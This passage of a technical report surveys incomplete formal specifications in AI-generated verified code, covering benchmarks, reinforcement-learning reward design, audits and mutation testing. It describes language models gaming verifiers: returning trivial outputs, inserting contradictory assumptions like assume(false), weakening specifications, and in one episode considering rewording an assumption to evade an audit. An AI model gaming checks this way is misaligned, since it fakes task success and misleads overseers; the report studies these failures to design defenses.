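Order and counts together determine a list, so this specification is complete. Moving the brackets in the original condition would not have been enough:

```
for all x: ((x in result) == (x in l)) and count(x, result) == 1
```

This version requires the result to contain every whole number once, which no finite list can do. Silva and colleagues call a specification *infeasible* if some valid input has no acceptable output. No correct program can exist for such a specification, so trying to write one would at least reveal the mistake. The mistake in the original version was hard to notice because a program and a proof were so easy to find.

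### How often the benchmark's proofs concerned the wrong task

*Vericoding* means having a language model write a program together with a proof that it meets a given formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* contains 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They come from earlier verification benchmarks, collections of programming exercises, and the documentation of mathematical libraries. Language models translated many of the tasks from one language into another.

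Nine models attempted the tasks that had passed the quality checks. They usually had five attempts at each task and saw the verifier's error messages after every failure. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The Lean figure excludes 4,006 tasks from the FVAPPS collection, which the researchers reported separately because its specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. The combined success rate on those tasks was 42%. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the comparison fits the expectation that weaker specifications are easier to satisfy.

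The researchers then read five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. The sample was at most 125 outputs, with eight or nine sources per language, so these percentages are imprecise. They still suggest that about a quarter of the proofs were about something other than the intended task.

Translating a specification can also carry over its weaknesses. One Lean task concerns convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers into a third. Its specification constrains only the length of the output, so a list of zeros of the right length passes. The Verus translation has the same gap.

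### Should a trivial solution count?

The benchmark counts the solution to LC0033 as a success. Its researchers say that models "correctly" gave trivial solutions when specifications were weak, and that these specifications are still valid tasks, though not the intended ones. They put the responsibility on whoever writes the specification. This is a reasonable way to score the models, because in the main experiment they received no plain-language description of the program's purpose. The researchers also deliberately kept some incomplete and inconsistent specifications, since repairing specifications is part of verification work.

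Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view in *AlgoVeri*. Their benchmark has 77 textbook algorithms, with specifications that experts wrote to mean the same thing in Dafny, Verus and Lean. When a program passes the verifier, a language model judges whether it implements the requested algorithm. To filter out "spec gaming", only programs that pass both checks earn full marks. The second check lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny from 56% to 40%, and GPT-5.3 Codex's in Lean from 23% to 12%.

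These drops don't measure how many specifications were incomplete, because the judge also rejects programs for other reasons. Some return the right outputs by a simpler method than the task requested, which affects speed but not the input-output table. Others cheat in the proof, for example by adding a contradictory assumption, from which anything can be proved. A complete specification wouldn't prevent that.

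Which score to use depends on what one wants to know. The LC0033 proof is evidence that the model can find a program and prove a theorem about it, but not that the model can write a program that removes duplicates from a list. Someone who wants working programs should therefore count the result as a failure, even though the fault lies in the specification.

Models have become better at proofs since the vericoding study. In DafnyBench, an older benchmark, the model is given the code and specifications of 782 programs and only has to add the hints Dafny needs. The best success rate for a single model was 68% in June 2024 and 89% in the vericoding study. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026 a developer added 26 tasks in SPARK, a language for verified software, to the vericoding benchmark. According to the developer's forum post, *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*,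 a model small enough to run on a desktop computer solved 25 of them.

Higher success rates don't make the specifications more complete. A better prover can prove more programs correct, both useful and degenerate. On a set of harder tasks, *AxDafny* therefore adds a check independent of the formal specification. It compiles the verified programs to Python and runs them on the tests that came with the original programming problems.

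### Specifications that every program satisfies

LC0033 at least requires the output to be in order and free of duplicates. Some specifications require nothing, so a verifier accepts any program for them.

The simplest incomplete specification has the postcondition `ensures true`, which every output satisfies. People rarely write this by mistake, but a model that can edit the specification can use it to make the proof trivial. A model that translates specifications can also substitute it for a postcondition that is hard to express. The vericoding researchers stopped models from changing the specifications during the experiment and had a language model compare each translation with its source.

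The same risk arises when a model writes both the program and the specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has models write both for 189 Lean tasks that the researchers checked by hand. The model must then prove that its program meets the researchers' specification instead of its own, so writing a weak specification doesn't help.

A specification can also be empty because no input meets its precondition:

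```
requires x > 0 and x < 0
ensures  false
```

If a specification has no valid inputs, every program passes, even when the property is `false`, which no output satisfies. Silva and colleagues call such a specification *vacuous* and treat it separately. They need a separate case because two programs can't differ on valid inputs when there are none, so counting the functions that satisfy the specification would classify it as complete.

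In property-based testing, a vacuous precondition is easy to notice because the generator can't produce any valid input, but a verifier given one may report success. Silva and colleagues check for this by adding the line `assert false` where only the precondition and its consequences should hold. If Dafny can prove that line, the assumptions contradict each other. If it can't, the precondition may still be impossible to meet, since the solver doesn't find every contradiction. Running the program on one valid input shows that the precondition can be met. The developer of the SPARK tasks guards against a related mistake by rejecting any submission for which the verifier generated no checks.

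A precondition that is too narrow can also make a task trivial. If a sorting function's specification covers only lists that are already in order, the function can satisfy it by returning its input.

The last kind of empty proof depends on whether the program has to finish. *Partial correctness* means that if the program finishes, its output satisfies the postcondition. *Total correctness* means that it also finishes on every valid input. Under partial correctness, this program is a correct sort, and a correct version of every other function:

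```
while true: do nothing
```

A program that loops forever on the condition `true` never returns a wrong output because it never returns at all. The proof that it meets its specification is short. A verifier may assume that a loop's condition is false after the loop ends. Here the condition is `true`, so the assumption is a contradiction, and any postcondition follows from it. A test would expose the program at once because it would hang.

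Dafny requires a proof that the program finishes unless the programmer switches off this requirement with the clause `decreases *`. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) had models add specifications and hints to existing Dafny programs. They had to forbid the models to use `decreases *`, and they also forbade unproved assumptions and the removal of tests.

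### How often are model-written specifications too weak?

The studies that measure this use conflicting terms. In VERINA, Ye and colleagues call a postcondition "unsound" if it accepts wrong outputs, and "incomplete" if it is too strict and rejects correct ones. This report has so far called a specification incomplete if it admits other functions, which usually makes it "unsound" in VERINA's terms. Silva and colleagues call a specification "weak" if it allows more than one output for some valid input, and "strong" if it allows exactly one for every valid input.

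One of VERINA's tasks shows how much a postcondition has to say. The program removes the item at position `k` from a list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the right output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The researchers' postcondition has three parts, and dropping any of them lets a wrong output through:

| Part of the postcondition | Wrong output that only this part excludes |
|---|---|
| the output is one item shorter than the input | [1, 2, 4] |
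| items before position `k` stay the same | [2, 2, 4, 5] |
| later items move one place to the left | [1, 2, 4, 4] |

The best model that Ye and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, wrote specifications that were neither too weak nor too strict for 52.3% of the tasks. The rest include every kind of failure, so at most 47.7% were too weak. According to Zhao and colleagues, the company Harmonic found errors in 10% of the reference specifications.

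Silva and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of weak specifications. They examined 3,910 Dafny methods whose code had passed verification. For 3,323 (85%), they produced a second program that satisfies the same specification and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. They found most of these second programs by making small changes to the original code.

The 85% overstates how often models fail, because most of the methods come from VeriEquivBench, for which a model was asked to write one strong and one weak specification of each problem. The specifications labelled strong are more informative. In VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 252 of these (70.2%) were weak. In the other collection, Dafny-Synthesis, where people had read the specifications and assigned the labels, about 10% of those labelled strong were weak. Some of the weak specifications may be harmless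 because their tasks have several acceptable answers, but the ladder task has only one, and its specification was labelled strong.

Other studies found far fewer weak specifications, mainly when tests had already filtered the specifications. Faria and colleagues gave models 110 Dafny programs with descriptions and tests but no specifications. In 106 cases (96.4%) the resulting specification was logically equivalent to an expert's. Of the other four, three had preconditions that allowed too many inputs, one had a postcondition that was too strict, and none had a postcondition that was too weak.

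The tests explain much of this result. When one Dafny method calls another, the verifier uses only the specification of the method it calls and ignores the code. A test that asserts a known answer therefore passes only if the specification implies that answer. One task was to return a position at which a value occurs in a list, or −1 if it doesn't occur. A model first wrote these two postconditions:

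```
if index == -1: x does not occur in the list
if index >= 0:  index is a valid position and the item there is x
```

The code met both postconditions, but so would a program that always returned −2. The verifier couldn't prove any of the expected answers from them, so the tests failed. Requiring the index to be at least −1 fixed the problem. When Faria and colleagues examined 165 failed attempts by one model, they found seven in which the code passed verification and only the tests revealed a weak or missing postcondition.

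Such tests catch only the errors that their examples expose. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, asked 24 models to write preconditions and postconditions for 40 programming tasks as Python functions. They checked the postconditions against 603 handwritten examples of correct and incorrect outputs. Adding 1,662 automatically generated examples exposed some wrong answers that had passed the handwritten ones, and no model got every task right.

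Their example of a function that finds the largest number in a list shows that omitting one condition from a postcondition can let a wrong program satisfy it. If the postcondition requires only that the result be in the list, a program can return the smallest number. If it requires only that the result be at least as large as every item, a program can return 20 for [5, 2, 10].

Yang and colleagues found almost no weak specifications among those that passed their tests, although few passed. They asked six models to specify 164 tasks in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). To pass, a specification had to be valid Rocq, and a model had to prove that it accepted every known correct output. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the tasks. Most of the failures are little evidence of weakness, because many specifications weren't valid Rocq and the proofs were difficult. Even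 expert-written specifications passed only 30% of the time.

Across the six models, 107 specifications passed. The researchers then tested each one on ten wrong outputs and found no proof that any specification accepted one. This is encouraging, but ten wrong outputs can't establish that a specification is complete. The outputs came from slightly altered programs, and a specification like LC0033's would reject any that were out of order or contained a repeated value, so only an output with a missing value would show that it is incomplete.

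The program can also mislead a model that is writing its specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of a task and a C program meant to perform it. Of their 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong, but the models weren't told which. All 903 should have failed verification against a specification that followed the description. Some passed because the specification either was too weak to exclude the bug or described the bug as intended behaviour.

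For example, suppose a program for finding the largest number in a list starts its search from 0, so it returns 0 for [−5, −2]. A misled model might specify that the result is the largest of 0 and the items in the list. This specification is complete, but it describes the wrong function. Wang and colleagues had the model work out the expected behaviour from the description before it saw the code, but some wrong programs still passed verification.

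## How do search and reinforcement learning find degenerate programs?

Search and reinforcement learning both generate many candidate programs and favour those that pass the checks. They can find a gap in a specification without analysing it, because they keep any degenerate program that happens to pass. Degenerate programs are often short, so a language model or a random change to existing code may produce one long before it produces a correct program.

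### Choosing from samples

The simplest kind of search samples programs from a language model until one passes. If 1% of the samples are correct and another 5% are degenerate but pass, only one in six passing programs is correct.

Taking more samples makes it more likely that something passes, but it doesn't change this proportion:

| Samples | At least one passes | At least one is correct | The first to pass is correct |
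|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| 16 | 63% | 15% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 63% | 17% |

A tester who generates 100 programs probably has a correct one among them. But degenerate programs pass the same checks, so taking the first program that passes usually gives a degenerate one.

Harder tasks make the proportion worse. Correct programs become rarer, but a program that returns 0 or an empty list is no harder to write than before. If degenerate programs stay at 5% of samples, the results are:

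| Correct samples | Samples that pass | Passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 1 in 6 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1 in 51 |
| 0.01% | 5.01% | 1 in 501 |

Correct programs are a hundred times rarer in the last row than in the first, but the pass rate is only about one percentage point lower.

### How training reinforces a program that passes

Sampling leaves the model as it was, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model so that it writes rewarded programs more often. Most of the recent systems described below use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

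1. The model writes several programs for the same task.
2. A checker gives each program a reward.
3. The algorithm calculates each program's *advantage*, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group.
4. It adjusts the model to make programs with positive advantages more likely and programs with negative advantages less likely.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, give the formula for the advantage, where `std` is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

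```
advantage = (reward − mean(rewards)) / std(rewards)
```

Suppose the model writes eight programs, none of them correct. Three are degenerate and pass, earning a reward of 1, while the other five fail and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so the degenerate programs have an advantage of +1.29 and the failures −0.77. The update makes the degenerate programs more likely and the failures less likely, even though some of the failures may have been serious attempts at the task.

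The size of the push depends on how many programs in the group pass:

| Passing programs out of 8 | Advantage if it passes | Advantage if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A passing program is reinforced most strongly when it is the only one of the eight to pass, so a model may need to sample a degenerate program only a few times before it starts writing it regularly. Once all eight programs pass, every advantage is zero, so training doesn't move the model toward the intended function, even if one of the eight is correct.

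Max Tan's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives the probability that a group of programs contains both passes and failures, which the model needs in order to learn from it. If each of K programs passes independently with probability p, the probability is 1 − p<sup>K</sup> − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>. For groups of eight, it is 7.7% if only the 1% of programs that are correct pass, and 39% if the 5% that are degenerate pass too. The gap in the specification therefore makes such mixed groups five times as common, but most of the reward in them goes to degenerate programs.

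Correct programs also become more common, since they get the same advantage as degenerate ones in the same group, but they do so far more slowly. The model starts out writing the degenerate program five times as often, so training reinforces that program five times as often, and the difference grows as training continues.

Reinforcement learning can greatly increase the share of passing programs that are degenerate. Consider a simplified model with only three possible outputs: a correct program, a degenerate program and a failing program, with starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Each has its own adjustable score, and training follows the average update. By the time 90% of samples pass, about 88% are degenerate and 2% are correct. The correct program's share of passing samples has fallen from one in six to about one in 49. The numbers would differ in a real language model, where reinforcing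 one program also affects similar ones.

### How partial credit can lead to the gap

If every program in a group fails, a pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from, so researchers often give partial credit. In Tan's first experiment, a Dafny program that verified received a reward of 1, and one that compiled but didn't verify received 0.1.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of a reward, even one as small as 0.1. If three programs out of eight compile and none verifies, the three that compile again get advantages of +1.29, the same as if they had earned full marks. The model learns to write code that compiles, and the shortest such code may do almost nothing.

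Now suppose one program verifies, three others compile and four don't compile. The verified program has an advantage of +2.62, the three that only compile have −0.20, and the rest have −0.51, so training favours the program that verified. If the specification is complete, partial credit for compiling has helped the model toward a correct program. But if the specification requires only a nonnegative result, one of the short programs that compile may return 0 and verify immediately.

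Finer partial credit also needs care. A verifier splits the claim that a program meets its specification into *proof obligations*, such as showing that a postcondition holds or that an array index stays in range. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) group these obligations into five categories and reward a program for the share it meets. They note that with equal weights, a program that compiled but proved nothing about its postcondition could score about as well as one that proved the postcondition for a simple case.

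Ma and colleagues therefore gave postconditions the most weight when the model had to write the code. Suppose a task has obligations in all five categories and a program meets all of them except the postconditions. Equal weights would give it 0.8, while their weights give it 0.6. They also fixed the list of obligations before the model wrote anything. Otherwise, a model could raise its score by adding easy obligations, such as the loop invariant `true`.

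Partial credit can be worth this trouble. On DafnyBench tasks that required both code and a proof, a model solved 93.5% of held-out tasks when trained with Ma and colleagues' graded reward, 71.0% when trained with a pass-or-fail reward, and 66.1% before training. When the model was given the code and only had to write the proof annotations, the graded reward made little difference, with 76.7% solved against 75.2%.

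For these annotation tasks, Ma and colleagues also take facts from a reference proof and check whether the model's annotations are strong enough to prove them. When they tested this check by inserting each fact as an extra loop invariant, annotations with no useful content earned partial credit by passing most of the checks, because the verifier could assume the fact while proving it. Inserting the facts as separate assertions cut the pass rate for these annotations by roughly two thirds.

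### Evolved programs that did nothing

Researchers in evolutionary computing found degenerate programs long before language models could write code. Their algorithms copy the programs with the highest scores, alter the copies at random and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of what went wrong.

GenProg scored each candidate program by the number of tests it passed. When it was used to repair a sorting program, the tests, written by MIT Lincoln Labs, checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg's "repair" made the program return an empty list, which counts as ordered, so it received the highest possible score and a working sort could not score higher.

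In another project, the tests limited each program's processor time to stop programs from running endlessly. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so it never exceeds the limit. A limit on total elapsed time would have excluded these programs.

A third case came from Charles Ofria's experiments with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. To prevent mutations from speeding up copying, Ofria had the system test each mutant separately and delete any that copied itself faster than its parent. The test set only an upper limit on copying speed, so a program that didn't copy itself at all would pass.

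The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs but to copy themselves quickly elsewhere. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment. Some organisms then had a chance of passing the test because they only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and deleting any organism that exceeded its ancestors' rate.

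In the GenProg cases, Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or banning certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs, but they don't give success rates before and after the changes. They chose the stories in their collection from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection shows that evolutionary search can find such gaps but not how often it does.

### Image networks that collapse or hide information

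Training a neural network can reach a degenerate function in small steps, without comparing separate programs. Suppose a network must give matching outputs for altered copies of the same image, and training reduces the squared difference between those outputs. Halving every output cuts this error to a quarter, although the network has learned nothing about the images. Repeated halving brings every output closer to zero, and a network that always outputs zero has no error.

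The usual remedy is to require different outputs for different images as well, which no constant function can satisfy. Another remedy is to require the outputs to vary by a minimum amount across a batch of images. Neither guarantees that the network learns anything useful, since outputs can differ because of unimportant features, such as the images' average brightness.

CycleGAN, a system that converts images from one style to another and back, is trained to recover the original image after the round trip. When it converted aerial photographs into street maps and back, the restored photographs contained details that a street map doesn't show. The network met the requirement by storing those details in the map as a faint pattern that people could hardly see.

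This resembles the run-length encoder that stored letters in its counts. The round trip succeeded, but the decoder relied on information that the intermediate format wasn't supposed to contain. One remedy is to add random noise to the map before converting it back. A faint pattern is then less likely to survive, so training is less likely to produce a network that relies on one.

### When passing programs become examples

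A language model can come to produce degenerate programs more often even if its parameters don't change. In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B translate verified Dafny programs into Verus. Translations that passed became examples in the prompts for later rounds, so the model was likely to imitate them, including any degenerate ones.

In a test on 100 DafnyBench programs, translations were reused without the usual filter. At first, only one translation contained the contradictory assumption `assume(false)`, which lets Verus prove anything. The statement then spread until the model used it in all its programs. The number of programs that passed kept growing, but the number of correct translations levelled off.

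This first fault bypassed the checker, and a simple text search could block it. Aggarwal and colleagues then saw translations with trivial specifications and rarer debugging statements, such as one that allows infinite loops. They give examples of these later faults but don't report how often they occurred.

The full filter has three parts. Fixed rules reject known ways around the verifier, and a language model compares each translation with the original Dafny program. Another model then makes 32 attempts to satisfy the translated specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If any attempt passes verification, the system discards the translation.

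This last step tests the specification before its program can serve as an example. It could have caught the flaw in LC0033, where the empty list satisfies the specification. But it can discard a good specification if the task really has a trivial solution, and it misses any gap the model doesn't exploit.

By the end, Aggarwal and colleagues had collected 247 accepted translations and 579 pairs consisting of a specification and a program that exploited it. Those pairs may cover fewer than 579 faulty specifications, since the model could exploit one specification in several ways. Still, they show that trivial programs were easy to find more than a year before the reinforcement-learning studies of 2026.

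### What happened when the specifications were weak

Tan saw similar behaviour when using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on 618 Dafny programming tasks. For each task, the model received a description, a specification and an empty function body to fill in. Any program that changed the specification or used known ways to switch off the proof received a reward of 0.

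The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, which looked impressive. Because programs that compiled but failed verification earned partial credit, the share that verified was between 53.4% (if every failed program compiled) and 58.1% (if none did).

Tan then examined the model's answers that the training system had saved at each checkpoint for five of the held-out tasks. The programs became shorter and more alike from one checkpoint to the next. For a task called Cowbell Packing, the model's program returned 0, because the postcondition required only a nonnegative result.

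Another saved task asked for the area of a farm that remained after building paths. Its specification included a function that calculated the answer:

```
RemainingFarmArea(a, b) = a * b − a − b + 1
```

The postcondition required the result to equal this function's output, and the model called the function. Tan also classes this as specification hacking, but the problem is different from the one in the cowbell task. The farm task's specification is complete, and the model's program returns the right answer for every valid input. The program is useless only as training in how to work out an algorithm, because the specification already contains the algorithm.

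Five tasks show that both problems occurred but not how often, so we can't tell how much of the 0.581 came from degenerate programs. Tan defines a "hack rate", but it counts only verified programs that change the specification or use forbidden statements. The program that returns 0 does neither, so it would count as a legitimate success.

Tan's remedy was to filter the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated how closely each specification matched its description, how much of the solution the specification revealed and how hard the task was. The filter kept 1,149 of the vericoding benchmark's 2,334 Dafny tasks and 196 of the 677 tasks from APPS, the collection of programming problems used in the first experiment.

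Tan repeated the training on 919 of the filtered tasks and tested the model on the other 230. The table shows the average held-out reward in each experiment:

| Training tasks | Before training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| unfiltered | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| filtered | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |

The lower rewards are consistent with degenerate programs having inflated the first result. But the filter also removed easy tasks, and the second experiment drew on more collections and used a different answer format, so the comparison doesn't measure how much specification hacking the filter prevented. The final reward of 0.097 is also hard to interpret, because a model would get about the same reward if almost all its programs compiled but none verified.

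Because filtering left fewer easy tasks, more groups consisted entirely of failures, and the model learned nothing from those groups. Tan then switched to a model with 30 billion parameters and let it try each task up to four times, showing it the verifier's error messages after each failure. It solved 5.4% of the held-out tasks before training and 31.1% at the end. Tan warns against attributing the improvement over the earlier experiment to the error messages alone, because the model, the reward and the number of attempts also changed.

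The larger model's first attempt failed in 558 of 800 saved training episodes. In 293 of those (52.5%), its later attempts shrank to empty or nearly empty code. Such code can still compile and earn partial credit, as it did once in an example Tan describes. Tan didn't test whether partial credit caused the shrinking.

### Training a model to write specifications

A model that writes specifications can learn to write degenerate ones. The model is given a correct program and has to describe what it does. The verifier accepts any specification that the program satisfies, including `ensures true`, so rewarding verification alone encourages the model to write the weakest specification it can.

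Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, measured this effect in Dafny. They checked whether each generated specification covered at least the same inputs as a reference specification and guaranteed at least as much about the outputs. When they rewarded the model only for valid syntax and successful verification, the share of specifications that verified rose significantly, but the share that matched or exceeded the reference kept falling. The model left out conditions it couldn't prove and wrote trivial ones instead.

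Adding a reward for matching or exceeding the reference stopped the decline, but slightly fewer specifications passed verification. Unlike Tan's filtering experiment, this comparison changed only the reward, so it is direct evidence that the original reward caused the specifications to weaken.

A reward based on a reference can still stop too early if the reference is weak. Huang and colleagues give the example of a function that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference specification requires the item to be in the list if the function returns true, but it doesn't specify when the function must return true, so a program that always returns false would satisfy it.

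A model trained with the reference-based reward added a requirement to the specification that the function return true if the first item matches. The resulting specification was already stronger than the reference, so it earned the maximum score, and covering the remaining items would not have increased the reward. Of the eight wrong outputs that Huang and colleagues tested, the reference rejected two and the model's specification rejected five.

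Their own method rewards a specification for rejecting such wrong outputs. They run the correct program on an input, change the output, and check whether the generated specification rejects the changed version. A specification can earn 0.05 for being readable as Dafny code, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for verifying, and up to 0.50 depending on the share of wrong outputs it rejects. In the list example, the model trained this way wrote a specification that covered every item and rejected all eight wrong outputs.

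Under this scheme, a specification that says nothing would still earn 0.50, because it compiles and verifies. A serious attempt that compiles but fails verification earns only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give specifications such as `ensures true` and `requires false` a reward of 0:

| Specification | Reward without the rule | Reward with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| says nothing, verifies | 0.50 | 0 |
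| serious attempt, compiles but doesn't verify | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| verifies and rejects 6 of 10 wrong outputs | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The rule reverses the direction of training in a group with three empty specifications and five serious attempts that fail to verify. It changes the advantage of the empty specifications from +1.29 to −1.29 and that of the serious attempts from −0.77 to +0.77.

Huang and colleagues' main experiments test other parts of the reward, but they don't test this rule separately. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method produced specifications that rejected 22.24% of the wrong outputs on a harder set of programs. The figure was 19.11% without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, and 17.80% before reinforcement learning.

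Removing the reward for verification had the opposite effect. The specifications rejected 29.42% of the wrong outputs, but fewer specifications verified than before reinforcement learning. A specification can reject wrong outputs by rejecting almost everything, and `ensures false` rejects every output, including the correct one. Huang and colleagues need the verifier to exclude specifications that are too strict and the wrong outputs to expose those that are too weak.

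### An audit that overrides the verifier

Ma and colleagues give the model a fixed specification and check that it stays fixed. They run an audit on every submission. One part compares the submitted specification with the original, and the other looks for statements that tell the verifier to accept a claim without proof. If the audit fails, a successful verification earns no bonus, and the score falls below that of an honest partial solution:

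| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| verifies and passes the audit | 2 to 3 |
| honest partial solution | 0 to 1 |
| verifies after changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
| no submission | −1.5 |
| assumes something it should have proved | −2 or less |

The penalty for submitting nothing prevents another degenerate strategy. Early in training, most submissions scored close to zero, so submitting nothing was no worse than trying. Without the penalty, the share of episodes with no submission rose over the first 20 training steps.

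On DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit at the start of training, depending on the model. For the largest model, with 35 billion parameters, the failure rate fell almost to zero. On SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on changes to real Python projects, the failure rate ended at 0.4% when the model had to write both code and proof. Because these rates cover whole training runs, they are much stronger evidence than a few saved examples.

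These results show that models stopped submitting programs that failed the audit, but not what would have happened without it. Ma and colleagues compared graded rewards with pass-or-fail rewards and used the audit in both cases, so the improvement from 71.0% to 93.5% doesn't measure the audit's effect.

One saved episode shows why the penalty was made so large. The model worked out that the task's specification was impossible to satisfy. It then added an unproved assumption, and the verifier reported that every obligation had been met. The audit caught the assumption and penalized the submission. In the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit. This is a single example, but it shows that a model may respond to a blocked shortcut by looking for another.

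The audit prevents changes to the specification but doesn't check whether it is complete. The program that returns 0 for Cowbell Packing doesn't change the specification and adds no assumptions, so it would pass the audit and earn the highest score. After training, Ma and colleagues' largest model produced verified programs for every held-out SWE-Proof task that required both code and proof, which shows that these programs met the given specifications.

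In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues added an independent check. The model had to write a verified Python program that captured the required behaviour and also fix the original project. They ran the project's hidden tests on the fix, so a useless fix could fail even when the accompanying program had a valid proof. Training raised the share of verified programs from 76.1% to 88.1% and the share of fixes that passed the hidden tests from 59.6% to 72.5%. The difference between the two final figures doesn't measure how many specifications were weak, because the verifier checked the Python program while the tests checked the fix.

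## How can one find out what a set of properties lets through?

A tester can look for gaps in a specification before a search or training process finds them. Each method below looks for a wrong program that satisfies the properties. The least demanding method needs only a handful of useless programs, and the most demanding has a language model write new ones. If a wrong program passes, the specification is incomplete. Finding none is weaker evidence that the specification is complete, and its strength depends on which wrong programs the method can produce.

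### Start with programs known to be useless

The first audit runs the properties on a fixed list of degenerate programs. For a function from lists to lists, a few lines of Python are enough:

```
candidates = [
    lambda xs: [],                # returns an empty list
    lambda xs: [0],               # returns another constant
    lambda xs: xs,                # returns its input
    lambda xs: xs[:1] * len(xs),  # repeats the first item
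]
```

A program that returns a constant passes invariance checks, one that returns its input unchanged passes idempotence and round-trip checks, and one that repeats the first item passes checks of order and length. The audit takes about as long as running the tests four times. The tester has to choose the constants with some care, because someone who tries only 7 will find that it fails f(−x) = −f(x) and may not notice that 0 passes.

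Programmers already do something similar to ordinary test suites. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) introduced *extreme mutation*, which deletes a function's body and reruns the tests. If the function must return a value, it returns a default such as 0, `false` or an empty string. A function is *pseudo-tested* if the tests run it but none fails when its body is deleted.

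In their example, a test adds 6 to a counter that starts at 0 and then checks that the total is even. The test runs every line of the code, but it also passes when `add` does nothing, because 0 is even too.

Niedermayr and colleagues try two default return values for each type, such as 0 and 1, and count a function as pseudo-tested only if both versions survive the tests. If only one survives, *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) calls the function partially tested. In an audit of properties, one survivor is enough to show that the properties let a degenerate program through. *Descartes* (2018), which presents a tool for extreme mutation, replaces the body of a factorial function first with `return 0` and then with `return 1`. If the only property were f(n) = n × f(n − 1), `return 1` would fail at n = 2, but `return 0` would always pass.

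Pseudo-tested functions are common. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) examined 28,808 functions in 21 Java projects and found that 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested, with the share ranging from 1% to 46% per project. They reviewed 101 of these functions with the developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth more testing. Returning a constant can even be acceptable. Java's `hashCode` must give equal objects equal codes, so a version that always returns the same number still meets its specification, as Niedermayr and colleagues note.

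These rates are for ordinary test suites, but one case has the same cause as the gaps in metamorphic relations. A class in the Commons IO library writes the same data to two output streams. Its test checked only that the two streams had the same contents, so it passed even when the `write` function did nothing and both streams stayed empty. Vera-Pérez and colleagues fixed the test by comparing each stream with the data it should have contained.

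Extreme mutation deletes whole function bodies, so it can miss smaller gaps. In *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2024) deleted single statements in 27 Java projects. They found 722 statements whose removal made no test fail, and 48% of these were in functions that were not pseudo-tested. *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) instead forces each decision the other way and checks whether a test fails.

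Small changes to a program can miss a gap in its tests that a large change reveals. In the Java library jsoup, the tests caught all 69 small mutations of the function `load`, because each one made the program crash. When Vera-Pérez and colleagues removed the function's whole body, nothing crashed and every test passed.

### How FitSpec finds the smallest survivor

FitSpec produces wrong functions by changing a correct one. It needs the correct function and a list of properties, but not the source code. It then works as follows:

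1. It picks one or more inputs and gives each a wrong output, leaving the function unchanged everywhere else.
2. It lists these mutants in order of size, which by default is the number of altered inputs plus the sizes of those inputs and their new outputs.
3. It runs every property on every mutant, using small test values first. A property *kills* a mutant that violates it.
4. It reports how many mutants survived all the properties and shows the smallest survivor.

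FitSpec starts with 500 mutants and 1,000 test values per property, and increases both by half after each round until it reaches its time limit, which is five seconds by default. It goes through the mutants in order of size, so the tester sees a simple counterexample. Out of 4,000 mutants, the three survivors that revealed the missing counts in the sorting properties all changed a single list of three items.

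Braquehais and Runciman used these reports to improve the properties of their set library step by step. They began with eight properties for six functions: membership, insertion, deletion, union, intersection and containment. Of 750 mutants, 49 survived. The smallest claimed that the set {0} is contained in the empty set, which exposed the gap in the containment properties described earlier. Braquehais and Runciman replaced those two properties with one that settles every case:

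```
for all s, t: subset(s, t) == (every member of s is in t)
```

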